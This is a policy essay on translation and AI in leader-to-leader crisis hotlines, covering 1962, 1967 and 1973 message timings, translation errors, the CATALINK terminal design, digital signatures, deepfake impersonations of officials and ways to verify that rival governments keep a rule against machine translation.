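Software that translated instantly would have saved at most 22 minutes, or 16%. Carrying paper to the president and then getting his answers onto the line took 34 minutes. An office that wants to answer faster has reason to speed up those steps before it replaces the translator.

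Moscow seems to have been quicker. Kosygin sent his second message five minutes after Johnson sent his first reply, and began it by saying he had read that reply. If the clocks are right, a Soviet translator must have been reading aloud almost beside him.

### Mistakes people made

The same documents contain several human errors. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson told Kosygin that aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin answered that he had passed on the news about the "Liberty Type Ship". Somebody in Moscow had apparently taken the ship's name for a class of wartime cargo vessel. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint, an American official noticed the mistake and corrected it by telephone 22 minutes after the reply arrived. A current language model would probably not have made this error. The official could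 catch it because Kosygin's reply happened to name the ship. The simplest safeguard is for every reply to repeat names, places and times, so that the original sender can see what the other side understood.

Another error occurred when American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and used it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, told Thompson that he had been startled and that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The operators' chat is suitable for asking about a garbled character, but not for questions of meaning or courtesy. If the salutation had been part of the text that Johnson approved, Thompson might have caught the mistake.

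Quick translations also lost meaning. On the telephone on 5 June, McNamara read Johnson a sentence about the great powers' responsibility "to attempt to end" the conflict. The official translation has "to secure the immediate cessation" of it, which is a stronger demand. McNamara did not read out Kosygin's request that Washington use its influence on Israel, perhaps because it had not yet printed. The official translation also omits Kosygin's opening question, whether Johnson was standing by the machine. A translator who checked each sentence against the Russian would have noticed the omission.

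Some discrepancies are still unexplained. In the official translation of Kosygin's second message on 10 June, he says "the matter cannot be postponed". Davis, who had the texts with him when he interviewed Thompson the following year, quotes the line as "action cannot be postponed", which sounds more like a threat. Davis may have been quoting one of the variant translations that Johnson's staff kept on file, or he may have copied carelessly. In the first message that morning, Kosygin calls the Security Council's resolutions "invalid". He was complaining that Israel had ignored them, so he more likely meant "ineffective", and a list of disputed readings should include both words.

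McNamara, who was in the room, later summarized the first message from memory as saying, in effect, "if you want war, you will get war", a line that Miller reproduces. The summary leaves out Kosygin's condition and his proposal that both governments press for a halt. Nobody gave it to Johnson in place of the message, but it shows how harsh an honest human summary can be.

A paraphrase went wrong elsewhere in the same war. On 6 June the American embassy in Amman reported that King Hussein of Jordan had asked for an immediate ceasefire. The embassy corrected this in its next telegram, reporting that his words had been "I must have immediate end to the violent attacks", not "ceasefire". It later explained that he could not risk accepting a ceasefire by himself. Washington then told its embassy in Israel to pass on the first report and said that it could also use the later explanation. The correction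 would have been unnecessary if the first report had quoted the king.

Interpreters make similar mistakes with less time to fix them. In 2008 Bell interpreted Admiral Mike Mullen's words into Russian, while a Russian interpreter, also pressed into service, interpreted General Nikolai Makarov's into English. Bell broke in a couple of times to correct or clarify the Russian interpreter's version because he could see a misunderstanding coming. He also knew that one of his own words had not been quite right, but he had to force himself to forget it so he wouldn't miss the next sentence. The obvious safeguard is a second interpreter who only listens, which is roughly the role Bell played when he broke in.

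None of these errors is known to have changed a decision, but nobody can work out an error rate from them, because we know only about the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. Simple precautions, such as attaching the original, quoting exactly and reading names back, would have prevented most of them. Software could also help with some, as the checking program in clause 5 would.

### A time budget for 300 words

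The following estimate covers one Russian message of 300 words to Washington. The assumptions are rough, and a reader with better figures can replace them:

- **Transmission:** one minute. Bell called transmission on the present link nearly instantaneous, so the minute is for the operator to open the message and see that it is complete.
- **Sight translation:** 20 words a minute, or 15 minutes. In 1967 messages of about 180 and 200 words took 8 and 13 minutes.
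- **Written translation:** 10 words a minute, or 30 minutes, the pace of the written draft of the 200-word message. Comparing two versions takes another 10.
- **Machine translation:** one minute. A person who corrects the machine's draft needs 10 more.
- **Delivery:** five minutes, the typical figure in 1967, to a leader who is awake.
- **Reply:** 25 minutes to discuss and approve it, the middle figure from 10 June, and five to send it.

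| Handling | Translation and checking | Leader has the text after | Reply leaves after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's sight translation | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Two people's written versions, compared | 40 minutes | 46 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Machine alone | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Machine draft, corrected by a person | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 47 minutes |

A human sight translation followed by a machine check takes no longer than the time in the first row, because under clause 5 the program may not delay delivery. Machine translation alone is 14 minutes faster than sight translation. If both capitals used it, the sender would read the answer 44 minutes after writing instead of 72.

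The two-translator desk can use both of the first two rows. The president reads the first version after 21 minutes, and the compared version arrives after 46, just as the reply is ready for approval under these assumptions. Staff can then check whether any marked change affects the reply before sending it. In 1967 Johnson's office could not always do this, because the official translation sometimes took more than two hours.

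The result depends mostly on the speed of sight translation. A translator working twice as fast would cut the machine's advantage to about seven minutes, and one working at half the speed would raise it to about 29. No public timings exist for Chinese.

The budget also depends on the translator and the president being able to reach each other. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) lists eight requirements for the proposed backup hotline CATALINK. One is that it should ideally work from an aircraft or a submarine, but none covers translation. A president who left Washington in a hurry might have a working link but nobody aboard who could read Russian.

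### When fourteen minutes matter

This comparison assumes a flight time of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile between Russia and the United States, and 10 to 15 minutes for one fired from a submarine near the coast. If a 300-word explanation arrived just after a launch, the sight translation would reach the president nine minutes before the land-based missile landed, but after the submarine's missile had landed. A machine translation would leave 23 minutes before the land-based missile landed and three to eight before the submarine's did. The saved time could be decisive when the president must choose how to respond. The Nautilus Institute's report argues that leaders already have little or no time for such decisions.

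But explaining an accidental launch should not take 300 words. This message has 25: "One missile left its silo by accident. It is heading for Alaska. We are not attacking and have ordered all other forces to stand down." At the assumed pace, a person could translate it in about 75 seconds, so a machine would save almost no time. That estimate is plausible, since Kosygin's 28-word reply about the Liberty took two minutes in 1967. In 1976, Washington and Moscow agreed on coded phrases that removed this delay for the emergencies they covered.

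A frightened leader may still write at length. The translator can then sight-translate over the telephone, so that the president hears the first sixty words within about four minutes of the message's arrival. Two governments that agreed on a reciprocal rule could also promise to put any warning in the first sentence. Human translation would still be too slow in one case, where the crucial sentence comes last and the missile is launched from nearby. A machine translation would serve the president better there, but clause 9 as drafted would not allow it because a qualified translator is available. A drafter could widen the exception to cover a confirmed missile warning, but staff would then have to keep a translation program installed and ready beside the desk, where people might start using it for other messages.

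When a crisis lasts hours, the minutes spent on translation matter much less. On 10 June 1967 Johnson and his advisers spent nearly four times as long discussing their replies as the translators spent on the messages. In the submarine case the president has eight or nine hours, and 14 minutes is about 3% of eight hours. But longer crises can include short deadlines. On 8 June 1967 Johnson wanted Moscow to know why American aircraft were flying towards the Liberty. He approved the message at 11:00, the operators sent it at 11:17, and it reached Moscow at 11:24. By 11:25 the aircraft had orders to return. Faster translation would not have helped, because most of the delay came before the message left Washington. An American official had already given the Soviet embassy the same explanation by telephone at 10:15.

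In a crisis lasting days, even the 39 minutes between a machine translation and the compared version matter little, and the desk would have time for a third reader. The letters of October 1962 were delayed by hours, but translation was only one reason. Slow translation matters least between India and Pakistan, where missiles have the shortest distance to fly, because their officials can write to each other in English.

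### What a call saves and loses

A telephone call is far quicker. At 150 words a minute, a leader speaks 300 words in two minutes, and an interpreter who repeats each passage in the other language takes about two more. A statement and an answer of the same length would take eight minutes, against 72 for the written exchange with human sight translation at both ends. Setting up the call takes more time. The defense secretary's line to Moscow had no interpreters on duty in 2008, which is why Bell was on it.

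Bell estimates that interpreters convey only about 80 to 85% of what a speaker says, and the speaker does not choose what is lost. Out of 300 words, 45 to 60 would be lost, and the whole submarine message was only 60 words long. Bell cited no study, and he had reason to prefer text because he ran a service that sent it. But his own experience supports the general point. After his first call for Mullen, he had no coherent memory of the conversation and had to listen to the tape to find out whether he had done well.

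A call is worth the loss when a warning must arrive within minutes and both leaders can come to the telephone. It is a poor substitute for text when a leader is making an offer with conditions, but the leader can send the same words in writing straight afterwards. The other side would then have the offer in about four minutes and a written translation to check it against within the hour.

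## What another state could verify

The promise covers the terminal and line that carry the text, the staff who translate it and take it to the president, and what else the president reads. Another state could check the terminal and line fairly well, the staff badly, and the president's reading hardly at all. But the terminal is where an AI intermediary is least likely to be, because translation and summary happen after the text has left it. Even if Washington hired twenty translators and promised Moscow that they would handle every message from the Kremlin, Moscow would not know who had translated a particular one.

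### CATALINK and the open terminal

CATALINK is the most developed public design for a terminal that rivals could both trust. Proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, it is a backup hotline meant to let leaders of nuclear-armed states write to each other when power grids, the internet and the ordinary hotlines have failed. It is also meant to let them write to several counterparts at once, which no existing hotline allows. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), published by the institute, describes three components. The Puck is a small messaging device that stays near the leader. ROCCS is a worldwide network of relays that passes messages from node to node by whatever radio, satellite or cable route still works. The Broker sits between the Puck and the network and picks the route.

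The idea came from Eric Grosse, who used to run security engineering at Google. In *Security at Extreme Scales* (2019), he observed that most recent progress in security had come from finding and patching holes in widely used software. For the most sensitive systems, he recommended going back to small, simple machines and hardening them jointly, "even between adversaries".

The 2020 report that the Nautilus Institute published with two partners lists specific parts for doing this. The processor uses RISC-V, an openly published design that any government can have made in a factory it trusts. The core of the operating system is seL4, a small program that comes with a mathematical proof of its correctness. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes this technique, formal verification, as proving that code correctly implements a specification, and notes that Firefox and Chrome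 both contain code verified this way. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows. The CATALINK team intends to use such proofs for both the hardware and the software.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If nobody specified that the program must never drop a word, a program that drops words could still pass. The proof also applies to the published code, so a Russian inspector in Washington would need to know that the device being inspected runs that code.

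CATALINK's approach to manufacturing makes this harder. Each state would build its own Pucks from its own suppliers, because no government would put a rival's electronics near its president. Washington would then have good reason to trust its own Puck but would know little about Moscow's. The 2020 report suggests an independent manufacturer, open to audit, for countries that cannot make the parts themselves, and two rivals could both buy from it. They could also use random sampling, as in quality control. If Moscow built twenty identical terminals, American inspectors could pick one at random for service and take the other nineteen apart. If Moscow had altered two or more, the inspectors would find at least one. If it had altered only one, there would be a one in twenty chance of that terminal going into service. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise an altered chip and that nobody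 swaps the terminal after they leave.

CATALINK is still a design. In 2020 its planners expected a first Puck prototype to take about 12 months and $10–12 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated page, says the prototype is still in development and handles only text. In December 2025 the institute's *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights "CATALINK"* announced that "the blueprint exists" and called on governments to adopt it. The May 2026 brief names no government that has done so. It says CATALINK needs the support of most, and ideally all, nuclear-armed states to become a global hotline. Germany and Switzerland, its two government funders, have no nuclear weapons of their own.

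### How much memory a language model needs

A simple terminal makes this rule easier to verify because a language model needs a lot of storage. The model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, that its developers set by training, and a computer needs all of them to produce each fragment of text. A fairly small model has 7 billion parameters, which can be compressed to 4 bits each, or 3.5 gigabytes in total.

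A terminal with 4 megabytes could hold only 8 million parameters at the same compression, roughly a nine-hundredth as many. It would still have room for its real job, since a thousand 300-word messages in Russian would fit at about 4 kilobytes each. So if inspectors find a few megabytes of memory and no outside connection, they can be confident that the terminal is not running a language model capable of translating diplomatic prose. They cannot rule out smaller machine-learning programs, such as one trained to sort messages by urgency, which could fit in 4 megabytes and which clause 6 of the draft rule also bans.

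The Puck in the 2020 report would fail this test. It has 1 gigabyte of memory, which is too little for the 7-billion-parameter model but twice what a 1-billion-parameter model needs. The designers may have added the extra memory to keep open the option of sending images and voice. A drafter who wants to keep AI out should ask for a text-only version with far less memory.

Inspectors would also have to count storage, because a device with little working memory could keep the model on a hidden memory card and read it in pieces. At 100 megabytes a second, reading a 3.5-gigabyte model would take 35 seconds. The device would have to repeat this for each fragment of text, so a translation of 400 fragments would take nearly four hours. That is too slow for most crises, but a model that only had to choose which messages to hold back could work much faster.

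"No outside connection" also needs qualifying, because a hotline terminal must connect to the line. The Puck encrypts each message before passing it to the Broker, so a model hidden in the Broker or elsewhere in the relay network could delay the message but not read or rewrite it. A model hidden in the screen is harder to rule out, since many modern screens contain small computers.

Even a perfect terminal delivers the original text only as far as its screen. A staff member could photograph the screen with a phone that has enough memory to run the 7-billion-parameter model.

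### Proof that nobody changed the text

Some of the worst changes to a message require no AI. The earlier example, a warning of an accidental launch, includes the sentence "We are not attacking," which in Russian could be *Мы не атакуем*. A program a few lines long could delete *не*, changing the sentence to "We are attacking." Such a program would fit on almost any chip, so showing that a terminal is too small for a language model does not show that it delivers messages intact.

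A digital signature can show that. It works like this:

1. Before any crisis, the sender's terminal generates two linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret, and officials hand the public key to the other government in person.
2. When the leader has approved a text, the terminal feeds it through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a text of any length into a short "fingerprint", typically 256 bits long. Removing *не* produces a completely different fingerprint.
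3. The terminal uses the private key and the fingerprint to calculate the signature, and sends it with the text.
4. The receiving terminal calculates the fingerprint of the text that arrived and uses the public key to check it against the signature.
5. If anyone has changed even one letter on the way, the check fails. An attacker cannot make a new signature that passes without the private key.

The signed text should include the date and a serial number. Otherwise an attacker could resend a genuine message from last month, or remove one without anybody noticing. If message 14 follows message 12, the staff know to ask for 13.

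None of this involves machine learning, so the draft rule allows it. The 2020 Puck would instead have both leaders hold the same secret key, which they would exchange in person. Its designers preferred shared keys partly because they worried that quantum computers might one day break public-key systems. Like a digital signature, a shared key lets the recipient detect any alteration. But both sides can produce valid messages with it, so neither can prove to an outsider which of them wrote a given text. With a digital signature, the recipient could prove publicly that the Russian president had made an offer. Some leaders would prefer the shared key because they would find it easier to make a concession that the other side couldn't prove to outsiders.

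Neither method shows that a human wrote the message. The terminal signs whatever its operator gives it, so the signature would be valid even if a program had rewritten a sentence. An intruder who took control of the terminal could also make it sign a forgery, so the institute's FAQ overstates the protection when it says that an impostor would have to steal the key physically. Someone could also force the operator to send a forgery. The Nautilus Institute's report suggests prearranged distress codes to warn the other side that the system may be compromised, which might help in that case.

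The sender's signature covers the Russian text but not the English translation that the president reads. A translator could sign the English together with the fingerprint of the Russian. The log required by clause 8 would then show who took responsibility for the translation and whether anybody changed it later. It would not show how the translator produced it, because a translator could sign a machine's output just as easily.

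A failed check can cause confusion, because a noisy line and an attacker would both produce an invalid signature. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a crisis exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in Geneva in February 2026 with four fictional nuclear-armed countries. As communications broke down, players found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. The staff should therefore ask for the message again by another route. If they tell the leader about the first copy in the meantime, they should say only that it failed the check.

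### Officials who talked to impostors

Impostors have reached many officials, mostly by ordinary telephone or video call, where there are no cryptographic keys to check. Only some of the impostors used AI.

In September 2024, Ben Cardin, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. The caller had approached him by email and was probably using AI to imitate Kuleba, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Cardin said he ended the call once the deception became clear (Bloomberg Government, *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official*, 2024).

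In June 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them on the messaging app Signal, under the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* reported that some recipients believed the messages at first, but Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, saw no public evidence that the impersonation had succeeded. Later, a fake of Singapore's prime minister appeared on a Zoom call and helped to steal US$3.8 million, according to Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*. The victim is not known to have been an official.

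Ordinary pranks have a longer record. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists 20 successful hoax calls to leaders, ministers and other senior politicians between 2003 and 2022. The Russian comedy duo Vovan and Lexus made 13 of them, and possibly a fourteenth. Walker attributes their success mainly to failures of procedure. For example, before the call to Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, in March 2022, someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence.

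Deepfake calls are easy to confuse with prank calls made without AI. *Crossed Wires* cites a call to the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, from someone posing as António Guterres as an example of a deepfake. Walker's list, which the same institute published, describes it as a prank call from July 2020 and gives no indication that the caller used AI.

The most dangerous known case did not involve AI either. On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began their attack on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Independent reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert and sent armed aircraft to patrol Islamabad and Rawalpindi. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, reported that the alarm lasted nearly 24 hours. Mukherjee said he had never made the call.

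Reports differ on how the caller got through. The Independent wrote that Zardari's staff skipped their usual checks, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes Pakistan's information minister as saying the call came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry. Both could be true, because a caller can fake the number that appears on a screen. According to RFE/RL, the same man tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, but American officials' checks stopped him. Rice then called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask about the threat, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. Pakistani officials could also have called Mukherjee to check before the aircraft took off.

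These cases support a simple precaution before acting on a threat made in a call, which is to ring back on a number agreed in advance or ask for a signed written version. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, instead recommends that the sender's device check a fingerprint, eye, face or voice before it transmits. In his own comparison, he rates voiceprints as offering only medium security and carrying a high risk of misuse. With all four methods, the check happens on the sender's own device, so the recipient learns only that the rival's terminal has reported a match. The draft rule would ban any version that used machine learning to authenticate a message.

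### Checking the translators

Once a message leaves the terminal, the sending government has to rely on what the receiving government says or chooses to show. The easiest assurance to give is a declaration, such as "Certified human translators produce the first translation of every leader's message." A state can lie in a declaration, but the statement still has some value because someone might expose the lie. Exposure is more likely in a country with a free press and legislative hearings, so Moscow could learn more from an American declaration than Washington could from a Russian one.

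A true declaration can also look false. Steins (2025) reports in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* that a workshop participant with experience at the US National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center described efforts to use AI tools there, including for translation. That centre exchanges routine notifications with Russia and is separate from the presidential translation desk. But a Russian official who had read the report might not believe a general American statement that no AI translates crisis messages. A declaration should therefore specify which desk and which task it covers.

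Visits would add some detail, since Russian visitors could see the translators, their dictionaries and the equipment at the American desk. They could also put seals on the computers. But they would see the desk only on the day of the visit, and the Pentagon could send the next real message to another room. The terminal is in the Pentagon's command centre, so the Americans would also want to screen off almost everything around it, and the visitors could reasonably wonder what was hidden.

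Joint drills would show that a desk can do the work. Each side could send the other an unannounced test message at 3 a.m., with a deadline, a hedge and an ambiguous verb, and ask for a translation. A 300-word translation returned within a minute would almost certainly be a machine's, but a state could hide its use of a machine by delaying the reply. The collection of difficult sentences described earlier would make a better test. The best model passed 42% of the hardest ones, so it would get five in a row right only about 1% of the time if its failures were unrelated. A real test might separate people from machines less well, because separate raters found a much smaller gap between them. Even a reliable test would not catch a state that used people for the drills and software for everything else.

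Exchanged translations look more useful, because they let the sender check the result and not just the procedure. Washington would return its English version of the submarine message, and Moscow could reply that it had meant "may" rather than "can", and rescue ships rather than salvage ships. Under the time budget for a 300-word message, the first English version is ready 16 minutes after Moscow sends the text. If a Russian who reads English takes ten minutes to check it, and each transmission takes a minute, a correction could reach Washington 28 minutes after Moscow sent the original. The president would have had the text for about seven minutes by then and would probably still be discussing a reply.

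A dishonest government could return a careful translation while its leader read a machine's summary. This would be odd, since the government would have produced the better text and then withheld it from its own leader. The sender could also abuse the exchange. If Washington returned a list of disputed words, Moscow could pick whichever meaning had become more convenient since it wrote the message.

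All these measures are better at catching carelessness than deceit. A visitor might notice an online translation service open on a screen, and a drill at 3 a.m. might reveal that nobody is on duty. Careless translators are probably a more common danger than a secret plan to have a machine translate the president's messages, so the checks are worth having even if a dishonest state could defeat them.

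### AI-text detectors

The remaining possibility is to run the returned translation through an AI-text detector, a program that learns from samples of human and machine writing and estimates which group a new text belongs to. Early detectors were poor. The one OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and the submarine message has about 300. The company withdrew the detector within six months.

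Detectors then improved greatly. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared four in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The best, a commercial detector called Pangram, had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives. It remained accurate on passages of 50 words or fewer and on texts that "humanizer" tools had reworded to hide their machine origin. Software can therefore now detect AI writing in ordinary texts, despite the common claim that nobody can.

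A detector that does well on product reviews could do much worse on hotline translations. The ideas and sentence order in these translations come from a human sender, whether a person or a machine translates them. A careful translator of a conditional threat also stays close to the original, and machines have tended to translate more literally than people, so good human work might look more like a machine's here than it would in a novel.

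Even a small error rate would cause trouble between rivals. If each desk returned one practice translation a day and the detector wrongly flagged one human translation in 200, each government would face about two false accusations a year, with no good way to clear itself. A government that cheated could run the same detector in private and have someone reword the text until it passed. The detector would also check only the translation that the government sent back, which might not be the one its leader had read.

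| Measure | What it can show | How a cheating state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal inspection | This device is too small for a language model | Swap the device, or use AI after the text leaves it |
| Digital signature | The text is unchanged since the key holder's terminal signed it | Use AI before signing or after delivery |
| Declaration | What the government says it does | Lie |
| Visit | The desk has translators and suitable equipment | Move the work after the visitors leave |
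| Joint drill | The desk can translate accurately at any hour | Use people for drills and software for real messages |
| Exchanged translation | A good translation exists | Give the leader something else |
| AI-text detector | The returned text resembles machine output | Reword it until it passes |

### What else the leader reads

No government would show a rival its president's briefing papers, so outsiders could not check whether the president received an AI profile of the sender before the message. CATALINK would send a read receipt when the recipient's device, called a Puck, decrypts a message. The sender would then know that the device had opened the text, but an aide could have been holding it.

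The sender can still learn a little from the answer. If the American reply mentions the rescue ships but not the offer about the bombers, Moscow has reason to suspect that the American president never saw the offer, and can repeat it. On a call, the Russian president could ask what his counterpart thought of the offer. An evasive answer would not prove that a machine had left it out, since the American president might have read it and decided to say nothing, but asking again takes very little effort.

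### How much verification the rule needs

A reciprocal rule about leader messages would rest mostly on trust, like the US–China understandings on AI, which have no means of verification. That would be a serious weakness in a missile treaty. States want inspectors for missiles because a state that scraps its own while its rival secretly keeps some is worse off than before.

A translation rule needs less checking because each government has a reason to keep it even if the other doesn't. If Washington has people translate Moscow's messages, the American president gets a text with an independent check on it, whatever happens in the Kremlin. If Moscow breaks its side of the bargain, it saves some minutes and a few salaries, but its own president bears much of the risk. This argument assumes that the rule improves what the president reads. It also applies to governments as a whole, and a tired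 duty officer may not see the same benefit in following the rule.

The argument is right about incoming messages, but a state also depends on how its rival reads its outgoing ones. Suppose Washington answers the submarine message with "Your rescue vessels may pass at 17:00 if they carry no weapons," and an AI in Moscow summarizes this as "Washington sets conditions for passage." The Russian president might take that for a refusal and send up the bombers, even though the Americans had followed their own rule.

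The table gives a rough idea of how much this matters by applying the illustrative error rates used earlier to six messages, three each way, as on 10 June 1967. Those rates are one message in 200 for a machine alone and one in 10,000 for a person and a machine working separately.

| Who compares a human translation with a machine's | Chance that at least one of six messages has a distorted condition |
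|---|---|
| Neither government | 3.0% |
| One government | 1.5% |
| Both governments | 0.06% |

By this estimate, a unilateral rule removes about half the risk, and most of the remaining risk comes from the rival's offices. The real rates are unknown, and the last figure is too optimistic because human and machine errors are partly related. But the reduction of about half doesn't depend much on the exact rates, because each government translates half the messages.

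The same arithmetic weakens the case for simplifying a reciprocal rule by leaving out the checking program. If two human translators shared half their errors, the risk over six messages would be nearly 6%, twice that of machines alone. These figures cover only ordinary mistakes, not tampering, which is a stronger reason to rely on people. But a simpler ban is worth less if neither government can tell whether the other is obeying it.

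A state can protect its outgoing messages without any inspection. It can attach its own human translation, signed together with the original, so that the other leader's staff have at least one version their own machines didn't produce. Before the president approves a draft, while the rule still allows AI, the drafters can run it through several translation and summary programs on an isolated computer. If, for example, two of five summaries omit a condition about weapons, the drafters can move it to the first sentence and try again. This wouldn't show what software Moscow uses, but if all five programs keep the condition, Moscow's is more likely to keep it too.

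A reciprocal promise could still help. Translators in both capitals could cite it when a superior wanted a faster answer from a machine, and it would remove some of the remaining risk even if the rival kept its word only most of the time. But an unverifiable promise can also make things worse. A government that believed its messages were safe might write them less carefully. In a crisis, either side could accuse the other of using a machine, or blame a machine for words it now regretted, and the other side could not disprove either claim.

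Negotiating the promise could also take years. Steins's *Securing the Signal* describes a Chinese working paper that supports better crisis communication only after wider security conditions have improved. Washington can instruct its own translators without waiting for that.

The better course is to adopt the rule for translators and briefings unilaterally and announce it, while seeking agreement on signatures, serial numbers and the exchange of translations, which both sides can check. None of these checks would require rivals to admit inspectors to their offices. They would reveal an altered word whether a machine, a spy or a tired translator had changed it, provided that the translation a government sent back was the one its leader had read.

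## Whether officials would go around the channel

A president can order that people translate every message, but a worried adviser may still use something quicker. If the adviser telephones instead, or a duty officer pastes the Russian text into a language model, the rule protects very little. Under the time budget for a 300-word message, a human sight translation reaches the leader 14 minutes later than a machine translation. Critics of the rule could say 14 minutes is enough to make people abandon the channel. Leaders and their envoys have used other routes many times, and in most cases we can judge whether they did so to save time.

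### October 1962

On 26 October 1962 a messenger brought a letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The State Department's copy, reprinted in Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), has a note that the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Kennedy's staff therefore waited eleven and a half hours for it. American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved the World*, by Khrushchev's son Sergei, blames a delay at the Moscow telegraph office and says the text began to arrive in Washington only after 6 p.m. Together the two sources give a rough breakdown:

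| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From delivery at the embassy to the time on the embassy's telegram | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| From the time on the telegram to the first text in Washington | About 6 hours |
| From the first text in Washington to the White House | About 3 hours 15 minutes |

The embassy translated the letter in the first of these stages, so translation took at most a fifth of the total, unless the translators were still working on later pages after the telegram's stated time. Even with an instant translation, Kennedy would have waited more than nine hours. The telegram was marked "Verbatim Text".

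The next day Khrushchev had a new letter read out on Moscow radio, adding the condition that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In the JFK Library's podcast *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours to arrive and that Khrushchev used the radio to speed things up. Sergei Khrushchev says more specifically that his father knew about the telegraph delays and hoped the new letter would overtake the old one.

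The broadcast was fast, but it confused the people it was meant for. Kennedy learned of it from a one-sentence news agency report, which he read aloud to his advisers. They had received a different letter the night before, and at first they thought Khrushchev hadn't said this. Once they accepted that he had, they wondered whether someone had overthrown him. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy that he and others thought Khrushchev had written the private letter and that hardliners had overruled him with the public one. According to the historian Max Hastings, Khrushchev had kept changing his mind. A broadcast letter would cause more confusion today, because AI summaries would reach every adviser's phone before a translator had finished the first page.

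On 28 October Khrushchev used the radio again, this time to accept Kennedy's terms. Soviet intelligence had reported that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock, and Khrushchev took this to mean an invasion was hours away. In fact an American station was repeating Kennedy's speech of the previous week. The announcer in Moscow began reading at about 4 p.m., an hour before Kennedy was expected to speak. In Washington, Robert McNamara read the message and cancelled a surveillance flight over Cuba due at 10 a.m., not knowing that Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes.

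This is the best evidence for the objection. At the pace assumed earlier, a translator would need 75 minutes for a 1,500-word letter, and Khrushchev thought he had 60. Even if the hotline had existed, he might have chosen the radio. But a strict channel could accommodate two other things that happened. Khrushchev had his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, tell the president's brother Robert that a positive answer was coming, and the Soviet news agency released its own English text, preserved in Khrushchev's *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*. Clause 4 of the draft rule lets staff deliver a sender's own translation at once if they label it, so a sender in a hurry can supply one and the other leader won't have to wait.

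Kennedy was also in a hurry. He replied the same day even though, as he wrote in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962), "the official text has not yet reached me". The White House released his reply to the press at 4:35 p.m., and the telegram carrying it to Moscow is timed at 5:03 p.m.

The 1962 letters show that leaders will abandon a route that takes half a day. The delay on 26 October was about fifty times the 14 minutes at issue here, and most of it was unrelated to translation.

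### The ambassador's telephone call in 1973

By October 1973 the hotline was ten years old and could be quick. On 23 October, after Israel broke a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain to Nixon. According to the notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), the first copy arrived at 12:36 p.m. and Nixon replied 34 minutes later, at 1:10 p.m.

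The following evening Brezhnev sent a much more dangerous letter through the Soviet embassy instead. According to the National Security Archive, Dobrynin telephoned Henry Kissinger just before 10 p.m. and dictated the text, which had just arrived from Moscow. Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together and warned that otherwise the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces worldwide to a higher state of alert.

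None of the published documents explains why Brezhnev did not use the hotline, but habit is the most likely reason. Dobrynin had handed a letter from Brezhnev to Kissinger's deputy on 20 October (*Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft, 20 October 1973*, Dobrynin, 1974). One of his diplomats read Kissinger another message by telephone on the morning of the 23rd, and Dobrynin himself read him one on the morning of the 24th. Dobrynin and Kissinger were also on friendly terms, and a transcript published by the National Security Archive shows Dobrynin offering to sing "Happy Birthday" in a call that May. The hotline also may not have seemed special to Moscow. Simon and Simon's study of 1967, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), argues that the Soviet Union gave it no particular diplomatic significance.

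Speed may have been part of the reason. According to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, a hotline message on 26 October began arriving shortly after 9 p.m. but did not reach the Situation Room until 11:35 p.m. If Soviet officials expected delays like that, a telephone call was the safer choice. But the Americans then took 7 hours and 40 minutes to deliver an answer to the Soviet embassy, so the minutes spent on translation would hardly have affected the exchange.

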